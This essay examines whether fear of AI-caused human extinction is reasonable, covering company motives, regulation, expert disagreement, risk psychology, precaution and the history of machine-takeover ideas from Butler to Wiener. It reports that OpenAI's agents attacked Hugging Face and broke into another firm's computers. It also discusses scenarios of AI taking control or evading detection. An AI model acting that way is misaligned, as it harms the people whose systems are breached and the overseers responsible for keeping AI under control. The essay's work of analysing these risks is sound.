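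The test is weaker than it looks. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must reach superintelligence first. Someone who believes this would want to raise as much money as possible. The belief may be self-serving, and Coxon called the race a "hubristic gamble", but people can hold it sincerely.

If the alarm were advertising, companies should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reported the reverse. He is only one witness, and outsiders can't check the conversations he described, though Hubinger publicly supported him on what Anthropic's staff believe. The timing of the warnings also counts against the theory. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December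 and had no product for years afterwards. A cynic could reply that the warning later helped him recruit staff and donors.

In *The death of humanity* (2026), Stephen Messer, who co-founded the AI company Collective[i], claims that the people who now warn of extinction predicted mass unemployment until about 2023 and switched when the jobs did not disappear. Altman's post and Russell and Dafoe's 2016 article do not fit that sequence. Messer also cites a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He treats the paper as proof that the scary story is wrong, but it also counts against his claim that the story is a sales pitch, because a company that needed people to fear for their jobs would have had good reason not to publish it.

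Companies have also acted on the warnings at some cost to themselves. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in late September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. Delaying a product costs more than publishing an essay, so publicity is a less likely motive. But OpenAI also had lawyers and regulators to worry about after its agents broke into another firm's computers, so these decisions do not prove that its executives fear extinction.

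### Rules that shut out rivals

The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks big companies like Facebook and Google are the ones that gain from fear of AI. In Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, he argues that such companies support new restrictions because they have compliance departments, while smaller competitors struggle to meet the requirements. If a law required a $5 million safety audit, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

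Eisman's accusation is of this kind. He said the companies knew they had no "moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors, and hoped regulation would give them one. He thought they were nervous because they were losing customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A law can have both sincere and selfish supporters, whom the economist Bruce Yandle called "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, applied the idea to AI regulation in 2023. The comparison is useful, but the fact that some people would profit from regulation does not show whether the fears behind it are justified.

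The companies' record only partly fits the charge. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. A licence could protect a company that already had such a model, although Altman said he did not want to slow down small start-ups. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after securing amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Since the bill would have spared small developers, Anthropic's qualified support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden them.

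Amodei's call for a slower pace is also an odd way to keep rivals out, because it would give them time to catch up. An agreement among the leading companies to release new models more slowly could still reduce competition between them, since each could spend less on keeping up with the others. Competition authorities would normally object to such an agreement, whatever reason the companies gave for it.

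Huang suspects nearly the opposite of what Eisman does. He told CBS that the companies were not asking for more laws but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", meaning liability for the damage their products cause. Both men could be right if the companies wanted a special AI law that replaced ordinary lawsuits with lighter duties. But relief from liability is not among the proposals Financial Express lists from Amodei's essay. The disagreement shows how easily critics can find a selfish motive for the same request.

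### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best-known critics of the attention given to the risk of human extinction from AI. Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research.

They have specific harms in mind. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that judged a person's gender from a photograph. None misjudged more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misjudged 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Police in several American cities have arrested innocent people after face-recognition software misidentified them. In January 2023 TIME reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions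 of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them.

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Hanna and Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American that August, citing harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. They wanted governments to regulate what companies were already doing.

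Science fiction is part of this argument too. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Gebru on the "huge power" of pop culture to shape how people think. He writes about the American military, where Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, once asked how the country would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds argues that such language hides duller uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets, which are already changing how armies fight. He also quotes the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli, who wrote in 2022 that a focus on "sci-fi issues" feeds a collective panic and neglects the actual risks.

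Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the public is in fact distracted. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasized its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

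The catastrophic headlines raised readers' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms such as bias. If talk of extinction distracted people from those harms, concern about them should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about the immediate harms than about the existential ones. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

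They are less informative about smaller or slower effects, and reading a few headlines is very different from weeks of front-page coverage like that of September 2026. A survey respondent can also be very concerned about every risk at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research funder has limited money. Gebru, Hanna and Bender's complaint is largely about such institutions. A researcher could test it by tracking whether regulators opened fewer discrimination cases, or funders paid for less research on bias, as extinction received more attention.

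### What a motive can and cannot show

A roofer who says a roof is about to leak will earn money from the repair. The owner should get a second opinion, but would be foolish to conclude that the roof is sound.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent before hearing from any company. If a company would be 90 per cent likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, its warning should leave the estimate at 5 per cent. If it would be 90 per cent likely to warn when the danger is real but only 30 per cent likely when it isn't, the warning should raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. A strong enough motive to warn can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, without making it evidence of safety.

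People who reassure the public about AI may also gain from doing so. CBS News put Nvidia's market value at $5.3 trillion, and Axios noted that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, can sell more chips if AI grows with fewer restrictions. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* suggests he may be "just talking his book", investors' slang for promoting what one already owns. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him, Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on customers using its products safely. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was promoting his own interests but was also a genuine optimist. Executives who warn of disaster may also be both sincere and self-interested.

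A wish for higher share prices does not easily explain why some people who don't work for AI companies also fear AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, told the BBC after Coxon's resignation that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable", Constantin reports. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both professors, also warn of extinction.

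Messer thinks most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. Academics do gain attention and grants from alarming research. But everyone who gives a warning gains importance if people listen, including the scientists who warned about asbestos, so knowing that someone has this motive doesn't help us tell a true warning from a false one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distrusts both sides. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), he calls Coxon's warnings "tall tales" and regards talk of AI killing more people than a nuclear war as speculation. He is just as scornful of Huang's faith that companies will hold back unsafe products, because OpenAI needs money and, in his view, has already shown that it will compromise on safety to get it. He therefore wants federal regulation even though he rejects the extinction warnings. Eisman cites the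 companies' financial motives to discredit the call for regulation, but Marcus sees those motives as a reason to regulate.

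## The case that fear is a reasonable response to uncertainty

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun know more about the computing behind today's AI than almost anyone, and they contradict each other about whether it could wipe out humanity. Most people who hear them can't work out for themselves who is right. The argument that public fear is reasonable starts from that predicament, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that disaster is likely:

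1. A layperson cannot check the technical claims.
2. Qualified people disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.
3. Nobody can undo extinction.
4. A layperson therefore has reason for some fear, even if she thinks extinction unlikely.

### Judging experts without being one

To check claims about AI herself, a layperson would have to predict how machines that nobody has built will behave. In practice, she has to judge the experts instead. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

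This evidence doesn't settle the dispute about AI. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, so credentials don't distinguish the worried experts from the calm ones. People on both sides stand to gain if the public believes them. Some researchers have forecast AI's progress well, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely in surveys. A listener can follow the arguments up to a point, but a fluent speaker may seem to win with a bad argument.

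Philosophers disagree too. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of the premises is false, and the philosophers sort the ways this could happen into "survival stories". Technical barriers might keep AI weak, or governments might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A critic defended the hope that developers will give AI human values, and the three replied in print that AI systems are likely to form goals that conflict with ours.

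Critics of the idea that AI poses an existential risk have argued mostly in the popular media rather than in academic work. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) tries to correct this imbalance by reconstructing three of their arguments for academic readers, including the argument that people will have several checkpoints at which to intervene before a catastrophe. The imbalance is poor evidence of who is right, because a philosopher who dismisses the danger has little reason to write a paper about it.

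The third premise, that nobody can undo extinction, is the least controversial. It matters because nobody would be left to learn from a failure that caused extinction, whereas engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes.

### Concern without imminence: an exchange in 2016

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made an early version of this case in reply to Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had claimed in MIT Technology Review that experts don't regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey that asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, in which 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few of the researchers saw a threat.

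Dafoe and Russell objected that asking people about dates doesn't show what they think about danger. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years" while warning publicly about the risk. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni's main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

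Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. That figure is weaker than it sounds, because only 29 answered and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. Dafoe was also not neutral, since he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. But anyone can confirm the complaint about Etzioni's question by reading the question.

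In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. His remaining disagreement with his critics was mostly about urgency.

In 2020 Etzioni proposed warning signs that would tell people when to start worrying. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test. In one such test, the machine reads a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Language models now do this easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers in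 several American cities, though only within areas their operators have prepared. Etzioni thought that by the time a machine passed the full Turing test it would be too late, so even under his approach people would have to act on incomplete evidence.

### What a small chance amounts to

An illustration with invented weights shows why a layperson might be concerned without siding with the pessimists. Suppose she divides the experts into two groups. One puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and the other puts it at zero. She finds the second group far more convincing, so she gives it 95 per cent of her trust and gives the first group 5 per cent. Her own estimate is then

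0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%.

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.5 per cent chance that everyone dies comes to 41 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. On her estimate there is a 99.5 per cent chance that AI doesn't cause extinction at all. The result changes in proportion to the trust she gives the worried group:

| Trust in the experts who say 10% | Overall chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
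|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 410 million |
| 5% | 0.5% | 41 million |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 820,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only the last row gives zero. To reach Jensen Huang's "0% chance" this way, she would have to be certain that Hinton and everyone who agrees with him are wrong, not merely find them unconvincing. Her answer would barely change if the calm experts were slightly less sure of themselves. If they put the chance at one in 10 million, the result of Andrew Ng's calculation for the Senate, that would add about 780 expected deaths to the 41 million.

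The survival stories lead to a similar conclusion without counting experts. Suppose someone gives each of the four stories a 50 per cent chance of holding once the others have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 0.01 per cent. LeCun can get close to zero because he is nearly certain of one story, that machines would have no reason to turn on us unless people foolishly gave them one. So a very low estimate requires great confidence in at least one story, or good confidence in several.

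The figure of 41 million expected deaths depends on the averaging method as well as on the weights, so nobody should quote it as a finding. It comes from adding up the weighted estimates, which suits a layperson who doesn't know which group has the odds right. Forecasters sometimes use a weighted geometric average instead, which multiplies the estimates and pulls the answer towards the smallest number. With 10 per cent from one group, one in 10 million from the other and the same trust as before, the geometric average is about one in five million, or roughly 1,600 expected deaths. If either group estimates exactly zero, the geometric average is zero whatever the other group thinks.

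### Dread and the unknown

People rarely do sums like these when they decide what to fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of his career studying what they do instead. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The professionals seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths, since their ratings followed the death counts closely, while the laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately.

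The groups disagreed most visibly about nuclear power. The League members and the students ranked it the riskiest of all 30, the business club ranked it eighth, and the professionals thought it much safer. The researchers suspected that laypeople were thinking of a bad year rather than an average one. When they asked how many people nuclear power would kill if next year were disastrous, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths. The official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of two million to one against it in any year.

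The groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Three measures together predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings "almost perfectly": how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal, and their own guesses at the number of deaths. None of the nine qualities predicted the professionals' risk ratings.

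Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summed up this research in *Science*. Across a longer list of hazards, the qualities fell into two clusters. "Dread risk" combines a lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more they wanted governments to regulate it.

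A superintelligent AI would score high on nearly all of these qualities, so Slovic's findings predict that people would fear it strongly whether or not it is dangerous. But Slovic thought that laypeople, though they often lack information, have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. For example, many people would rather face a danger they chose than an equal danger that a company chose for them, and they can prefer this without misunderstanding the statistics.

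The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, concluding that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead of public opinion. He accepted that people reasonably care about pain and unfairness. But a year later he wrote that the public fears shark attacks and nuclear power far more than experts do, in large part because people neglect the odds.

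One well-known pattern supports Sunstein. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's method to AI, notes that in many fields people rate the technologies they find useful as safer. But a technology can be both useful and dangerous, as chemotherapy is. The pattern suggests that people often judge both usefulness and safety by whether they generally like or dislike the technology.

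The measure that experts used in the 1979 study, though, is of little help in judging the risk of extinction. AI has never caused human extinction, but that would also be true the year before it did. A person who considers catastrophic potential and lack of control is at least considering features relevant to the risk, even if she can't derive a number from her feelings.

### When fear fits its object

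Philosophers have a more exact way to ask whether an emotion is appropriate. They call an emotion *fitting* when its object really has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Envy of a neighbour is fitting if the neighbour has something worth wanting, and fear is fitting if its object is dangerous. Fear must also be proportionate to the danger, so terror of a wasp is unfitting in most people even though wasps sting. In a paper published in 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to feel it. For example, amusement at a cruel joke can be fitting because the joke is funny, even when it would be wrong to laugh.

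Fear can be fitting and still do harm. LeCun complains that talk of doom has depressed secondary-school pupils. If so, adults have good reason to be careful how they speak to teenagers, but this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Fear can also be useful without being fitting. A child who fears a ghost in the cellar may stay away from the steep stairs.

Fear can be reasonable even when the person doesn't believe the harm will happen. The philosopher Robert Gordon argued that fear involves uncertainty. Someone who is sure she will lose her job tomorrow may be miserable about it, but she no longer fears that she might. People who find an old bomb in the garden are right to be afraid, even though most such bombs never go off.

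Suppose, however, that the bomb's fuse had rusted through decades ago and it could not have exploded. The family couldn't see the fuse, so they still had good reason to be afraid. Many philosophers would call their fear justified but unfitting, because the bomb was harmless. Others would say that danger depends on what a person can know, so the fear was fitting too. On the first view, the argument from uncertainty can show only that a layperson's fear of AI is justified. Whether it is also fitting depends on whether AI is in fact dangerous. If LeCun is right about AI, the layperson is like the family with the harmless bomb, and it would still be a mistake to call her irrational.

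### Neglecting the odds

Even if some fear is justified, people may feel far more than the odds support. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome is and largely ignore how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge the odds. A person who neglects probability may know the odds but barely respond to them.

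His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, which is about what a sensible bettor would pay. Other participants imagined a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, an increase of less than half for a threat 99 times as likely.

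In his own test, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average payment by 173 per cent. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the same change increased the average payment by 81 per cent. He acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant, so the test adds little to the shock experiment. Both studies also used hypothetical payments.

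In another experiment, the economist Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of a danger, one from industry and one from government. They gave more weight to the more frightening estimate, whichever source it came from. A public that hears experts disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, may therefore move towards Hinton only because he is more alarming.

These findings are strong evidence against treating the strength of public fear as a measure of the danger. People who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may be no more afraid than people who put it at 0.005 per cent, although they think it a thousand times as likely. But the layperson in the calculation isn't neglecting probability, because she gave the alarming experts only 5 per cent of her trust and her estimate would fall if theirs did. A frightened person can check whether she is neglecting probability by asking whether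 she would feel calmer if she learned that the danger was ten times smaller.

Neglect can also produce calm. Sunstein reports that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and then ignore the risks in those they consider safe. In one study, 90 per cent of participants said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a single car trip was one in four million. It may be sensible for one person to ignore a one in 500,000 risk of death, but a government responsible for 200 million people should expect the same risk to kill 400 of them.

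Sunstein also makes an exception that matters for AI. He writes that when nobody can assign probabilities, people may do well to focus on the worst case.

### Precaution in every direction

The precautionary principle, the rule about acting before the evidence is complete, has a mild and a strict form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the text of both. The mild form is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. It covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for cost-effective measures. The strict form came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It applies to any threat to health or the environment, and it requires the person who proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

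Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strict version of the principle gives no guidance, because it forbids both action and inaction. Suppose a regulator applies it to an AI system that designs drugs. Releasing the system might help someone design a poison, but blocking it might leave patients to die of a disease it would have helped to cure, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm from inaction because losses hurt them more than missed gains do, and because they wrongly imagine that nature is harmless unless people interfere with it.

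His objection defeats the strict version but not the mild one, as he accepts. It also doesn't affect the argument for fear, which concludes only that a layperson has reason to be concerned. Someone who takes both halves of the drug example seriously might reasonably fear both.

Sunstein later looked for a principle that would work better when the odds are unknown. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) draws on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. Under *risk*, people can put a probability on each outcome, as in roulette, while under *uncertainty* they can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. Sunstein names AI as a possible case of uncertainty. If he is right, the 5 per cent and 10 per cent in the worked example are false precision.

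One rule for such cases, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends the rule only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain above the minimum the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. He adds that the threat must be credible.

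Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology suited to this approach. AI fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, since the odds are obscure and extinction is unacceptable. But the condition that people care little about gains above the safe minimum is doubtful. A patient whose only hope is a drug that has not been invented cares a great deal about what AI might add. Sunstein calls such possible gains "miracles" and considers their loss a serious drawback of maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

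### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a small chance by a huge loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger demands $10 from a passer-by and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he refuses. The passer-by thinks the chance that the stranger can do this is one in 100 billion. A trillion deaths multiplied by one in 100 billion is 10 expected deaths, so by this arithmetic he should pay. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can always threaten to kill more people.

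Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Critics say the argument for fearing AI has the same structure. If a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction justifies concern because so many lives are at stake, a chance of one in a trillion might justify it too, provided somebody counts enough future lives.

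Unlike the mugging, the worked example involves a probability that isn't tiny. It is one in 200, and homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The loss is also fixed at the 8.2 billion people now alive, so nobody can inflate it to win the argument. The estimate comes from specialists whose reasons others can examine, whereas the mugger offers only his word. Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible would exclude the mugger, though philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as credible.

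The objection does succeed against people who rely on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, often argue this way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley say that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument and don't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending more on preventing catastrophes.

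American regulators treat preventing one death as worth about $13 million. Suppose a programme lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. It would save an expected 34,000 lives among 340 million Americans, worth roughly $440 billion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. It is hard to know whether any programme would lower the chance by that much.

### Being afraid and choosing a policy

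New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* raises a more ordinary worry, that fear leads people to overregulate and that they notice the damage only once the fear has faded. It credits the investor Peter Thiel with an early warning of this kind and notes that he has money in AI companies. The damage could still be real despite his financial interest. If AI could speed up medical research, every year of delay would mean deaths that the new treatments would have prevented.

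Etzioni had similarly complained in 2016 that predictions of doom often fail to consider the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell answered that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns aren't failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity. They were right that people can study a danger without giving up the benefits of the technology. But a pause in development might require giving up some of those benefits, so any argument for a pause has to take them into account.

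If, for illustration, a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,200 to save more lives than the delay lost. For the layperson who puts the total danger at 0.5 per cent, the pause would have to remove about a fortieth of that danger. It might do so if researchers used the year to make systems safer, but it might increase the danger if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on.

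A person who fears AI could favour a pause, independent testing, more safety research or no new law at all, depending on what she thinks each would achieve. She cannot work that out from her fear alone. Jacob Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who were afraid but kept building because they trusted their competitors even less. Gary Marcus rejects the extinction warnings but still wants federal regulation.

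Some measures cost much less than a pause. Sunstein (2006) suggests in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays a small sum now for the right to buy shares at a set price. For AI, a government could hire people to test new systems, or give itself the legal power to order a shutdown and leave it unused. If the danger turned out to be small, the country would have paid for the staff but kept most of AI's benefits.

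Sunstein also gives governments a reason to respond to fears that the evidence doesn't support. Fear is unpleasant in itself and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so when reassurance fails, a safeguard can be worth its cost simply because it calms them. By that reasoning, a minister could consistently believe that the public is wrong about AI and vote for an AI inspectorate.

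## Whether an idea's origin in fiction counts against it

Many people saw murderous machines in films long before they heard of Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun. Critics such as Jensen Huang count this against the fear of AI. In its crudest form, the objection is a *genetic fallacy*, which means accepting or rejecting a claim only because of its origin.

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, the year before he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Wells got the engineering wrong (his bombs keep exploding for weeks), but anyone who dismissed atomic weapons in the 1930s because they came from a novel would have made a serious mistake. Wells also wrote *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians invade Earth, and that has not happened. A reader who knows only that an idea appeared in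 one of his novels can't tell whether it will come true.

### When an origin does count

A belief's origin can be a good reason to distrust it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If a woman learns that someone once slipped her this pill, and that she has no other reason for her belief, she should stop relying on that belief until she has looked the battle up. Her belief was true, because Napoleon did lose, but she had no right to be confident of it.

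Her reasoning is a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Applied to AI, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Films alone caused a person to believe that AI could destroy humanity.
2. Film-makers would have shown murderous machines whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

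The word "alone" makes the first premise hard to satisfy. Suppose a nurse saw *The Terminator* at 12 and has since read Stuart Russell's argument about the robot that fetches coffee. If she would still be worried after forgetting the film, her belief doesn't rest on it. The premise may fit a viewer who knows nothing about AI except Skynet, but it is a poor fit for Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing the technology before he became alarmed. Some laypeople worry because scientists like Bengio do. To debunk their belief, a critic would have to show that films explain the scientists' views as well.

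The second premise is more secure, at least for the details of a plot. A thriller needs a threat, so writers have a reason to invent one whether or not it is likely. James Cameron has said that *The Terminator* grew out of a dream he had during a fever, in which a metal skeleton emerged from a fire, and dreams are not a way to learn about computers. But some film-makers consulted experts. The mathematician I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so its plot may owe something to an informed opinion.

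Even if both premises hold, the argument only removes a person's grounds for her belief, without showing that the belief is false. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an *undercutting defeater*, as opposed to a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent and discovers that her estimate came entirely from films. She should return to whatever estimate she would hold without the films, which may not be zero. To work that out, she has to consider the arguments or the opinions of experts. The layperson in the earlier calculation, who gave the alarming experts only 5 per cent of her trust, reached 0.5 per cent without relying on films.

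If an origin in fiction counts against fear of AI, it also counts against confidence that comes from fiction, such as feeling safe because the heroes in films always win in the end.

### Where the takeover idea came from

The idea of a machine takeover has a history in both fiction and nonfiction, beginning with a letter to a newspaper. If it had existed only in stories until recently, the first premise would look strong even for experts.

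On June 13, 1863, *The Press* in New Zealand printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". IFLScience identifies the writer as Samuel Butler, a British-born sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery, reasoning that people were creating their own successors by continually giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He proposed destroying every machine. He returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that had banned advanced machinery as a precaution, as Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* recounts. Many readers take the novel as satire, and it is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the letter.

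Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In it, a company manufactures artificial workers from something like living tissue and sells them around the world. The workers revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. This is a story about an oppressed class, and LeCun's complaint that people project human drives onto machines fits it well.

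The idea entered computer science through Alan Turing, one of the field's founders. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) described a machine that would learn from a schoolmaster, who could press one key for pleasure and another for pain. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

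Turing gives reasons for thinking that machines could become cleverer than people, but he offers little besides Butler's novel to support the further claim that cleverer machines would take control. Historians disagree about how much he was joking. If nobody had added to his argument, critics could fairly say that its decisive step came from fiction.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did add to it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also mentioned Butler and objected to people who dismissed Butler's prediction by saying that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was a real checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

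Wiener gave two reasons why people might lose control of such machines. First, a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has done it, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before she can stop. Second, people may give the machine a badly chosen purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Soldiers would have to train a war-fighting machine on simulated wars, and if the rules for scoring those wars differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation.

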